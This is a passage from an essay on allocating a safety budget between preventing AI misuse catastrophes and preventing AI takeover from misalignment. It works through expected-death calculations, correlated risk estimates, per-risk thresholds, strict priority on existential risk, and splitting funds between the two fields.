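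Links between the inputs can have the opposite effect. If alignment turns out to be hard, takeover is more likely and work to prevent it probably achieves less. Suppose there are two equally likely cases:

- Alignment is hard, takeover has a 1.9% chance, and the budget removes 0.02% of the risk.
- Alignment is easy, takeover has a 0.1% chance, and the budget removes 0.18% of the risk.

The averages are still 1% and 0.1%, but most of the danger is in the case where the money is least effective. As a result, the budget now prevents only about 23,000 expected deaths, compared with 82,000 when the analyst multiplies the averages.

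The two risks may also move in opposite directions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that learning that AI takeover is unrealistic could raise the probability of catastrophic misuse. This makes sense if the same systems are easy for people to control. Suppose human takeover has a 3% chance and AI takeover a 0.5% chance if alignment is easy, and the chances are 1% and 5% if it is hard. If both cases are equally likely, the averages are close, at 2% and 2.75%, even though one risk is at least five times as large as the other in each case. Research that showed which case was real could be worth more than work to reduce either risk directly.

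### Alternatives to a single total

People who distrust a total based on so many guesses could set a separate limit for each risk. A developer might promise not to release a model that has more than a 0.1% chance of causing an AI takeover or more than a 1% chance of helping to cause a pandemic. People can agree on such limits without agreeing on how many pandemics are as bad as extinction. Limits can also rule out tradeoffs that many would find outrageous. In the training example, the deadly takeover weighed as much as 820 misuse catastrophes, so under a single total, a method that made the takeover 0.1 percentage points less likely would have been acceptable even if it raised the chance of a misuse catastrophe from 10% to 90%.

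A limit on the chance of takeover can treat 0.09% and 0.11% as completely different, though nobody can measure that chance so precisely. Limits also don't help when every option breaks one. Amodei says Anthropic repeatedly found its own voluntary rules too rigid, because lines that seemed important beforehand looked silly later. That is a reason to revise limits as evidence arrives, but limits may not constrain a company that can loosen them whenever they become burdensome.

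Another approach, Bostrom's rule, puts existential risk first and counts deaths only when two options carry the same existential risk. It is appealing because nobody can reverse an extinction or a permanent dictatorship. The rule can favour spending on misuse over misalignment, as it does in the first example, where the budget removes 0.002 points of existential risk if spent on misuse and 0.001 if spent on misalignment.

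Giving existential risk strict priority can sacrifice many lives for a tiny reduction in that risk. If the budget could remove 0.21% of the misalignment risk, the funder would have to switch to misalignment. The switch would lower existential risk by a further one in a million but result in 27,800 more expected deaths. That reduction is also far smaller than the error in any of the estimates behind it. Strict priority seems more reasonable when the difference in existential risk is large enough that the analyst would expect it to remain after rechecking the estimates.

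A funder can also split the budget between both risks. This makes most sense when the first money spent in each field does more good than later money. Suppose half the budget removes 14% of the misuse risk, and the other half removes 0.07% of the misalignment risk.

| If misalignment work is | All on misuse | Split evenly | All on misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| As effective as expected | 200,000 | 197,400 | 82,000 |
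| Ten times as effective | 200,000 | 714,000 | 820,000 |
| Useless | 200,000 | 140,000 | 0 |

The figures are expected deaths prevented. The even split is never the best choice, but it is close to the best in two rows and achieves 70% of the best in the other. It also keeps experienced people in both fields in case new evidence shows that one risk is more urgent.

The case for spreading money across both kinds of work is weaker when the funder has good evidence that one is much better. People also tend to spread money too evenly, as participants did in Elga, Zhu and Griffiths's experiment, and a fifty-fifty split may only mean that nobody has made the estimates.

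Even if AI takeover is nearly certain, spending everything on preventing it may not be the best use of money. According to a reply in the comments on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, failing at alignment would undermine nearly everything else, but alignment still isn't the only important work, because tractability matters too. If takeover has a 90% chance of coming first, preventing later misuse has only a tenth of the value it would otherwise have. It would still be the better use of money if each dollar spent on it did more than ten times as much good, in the futures that avoid a takeover, as a dollar spent on preventing takeover.
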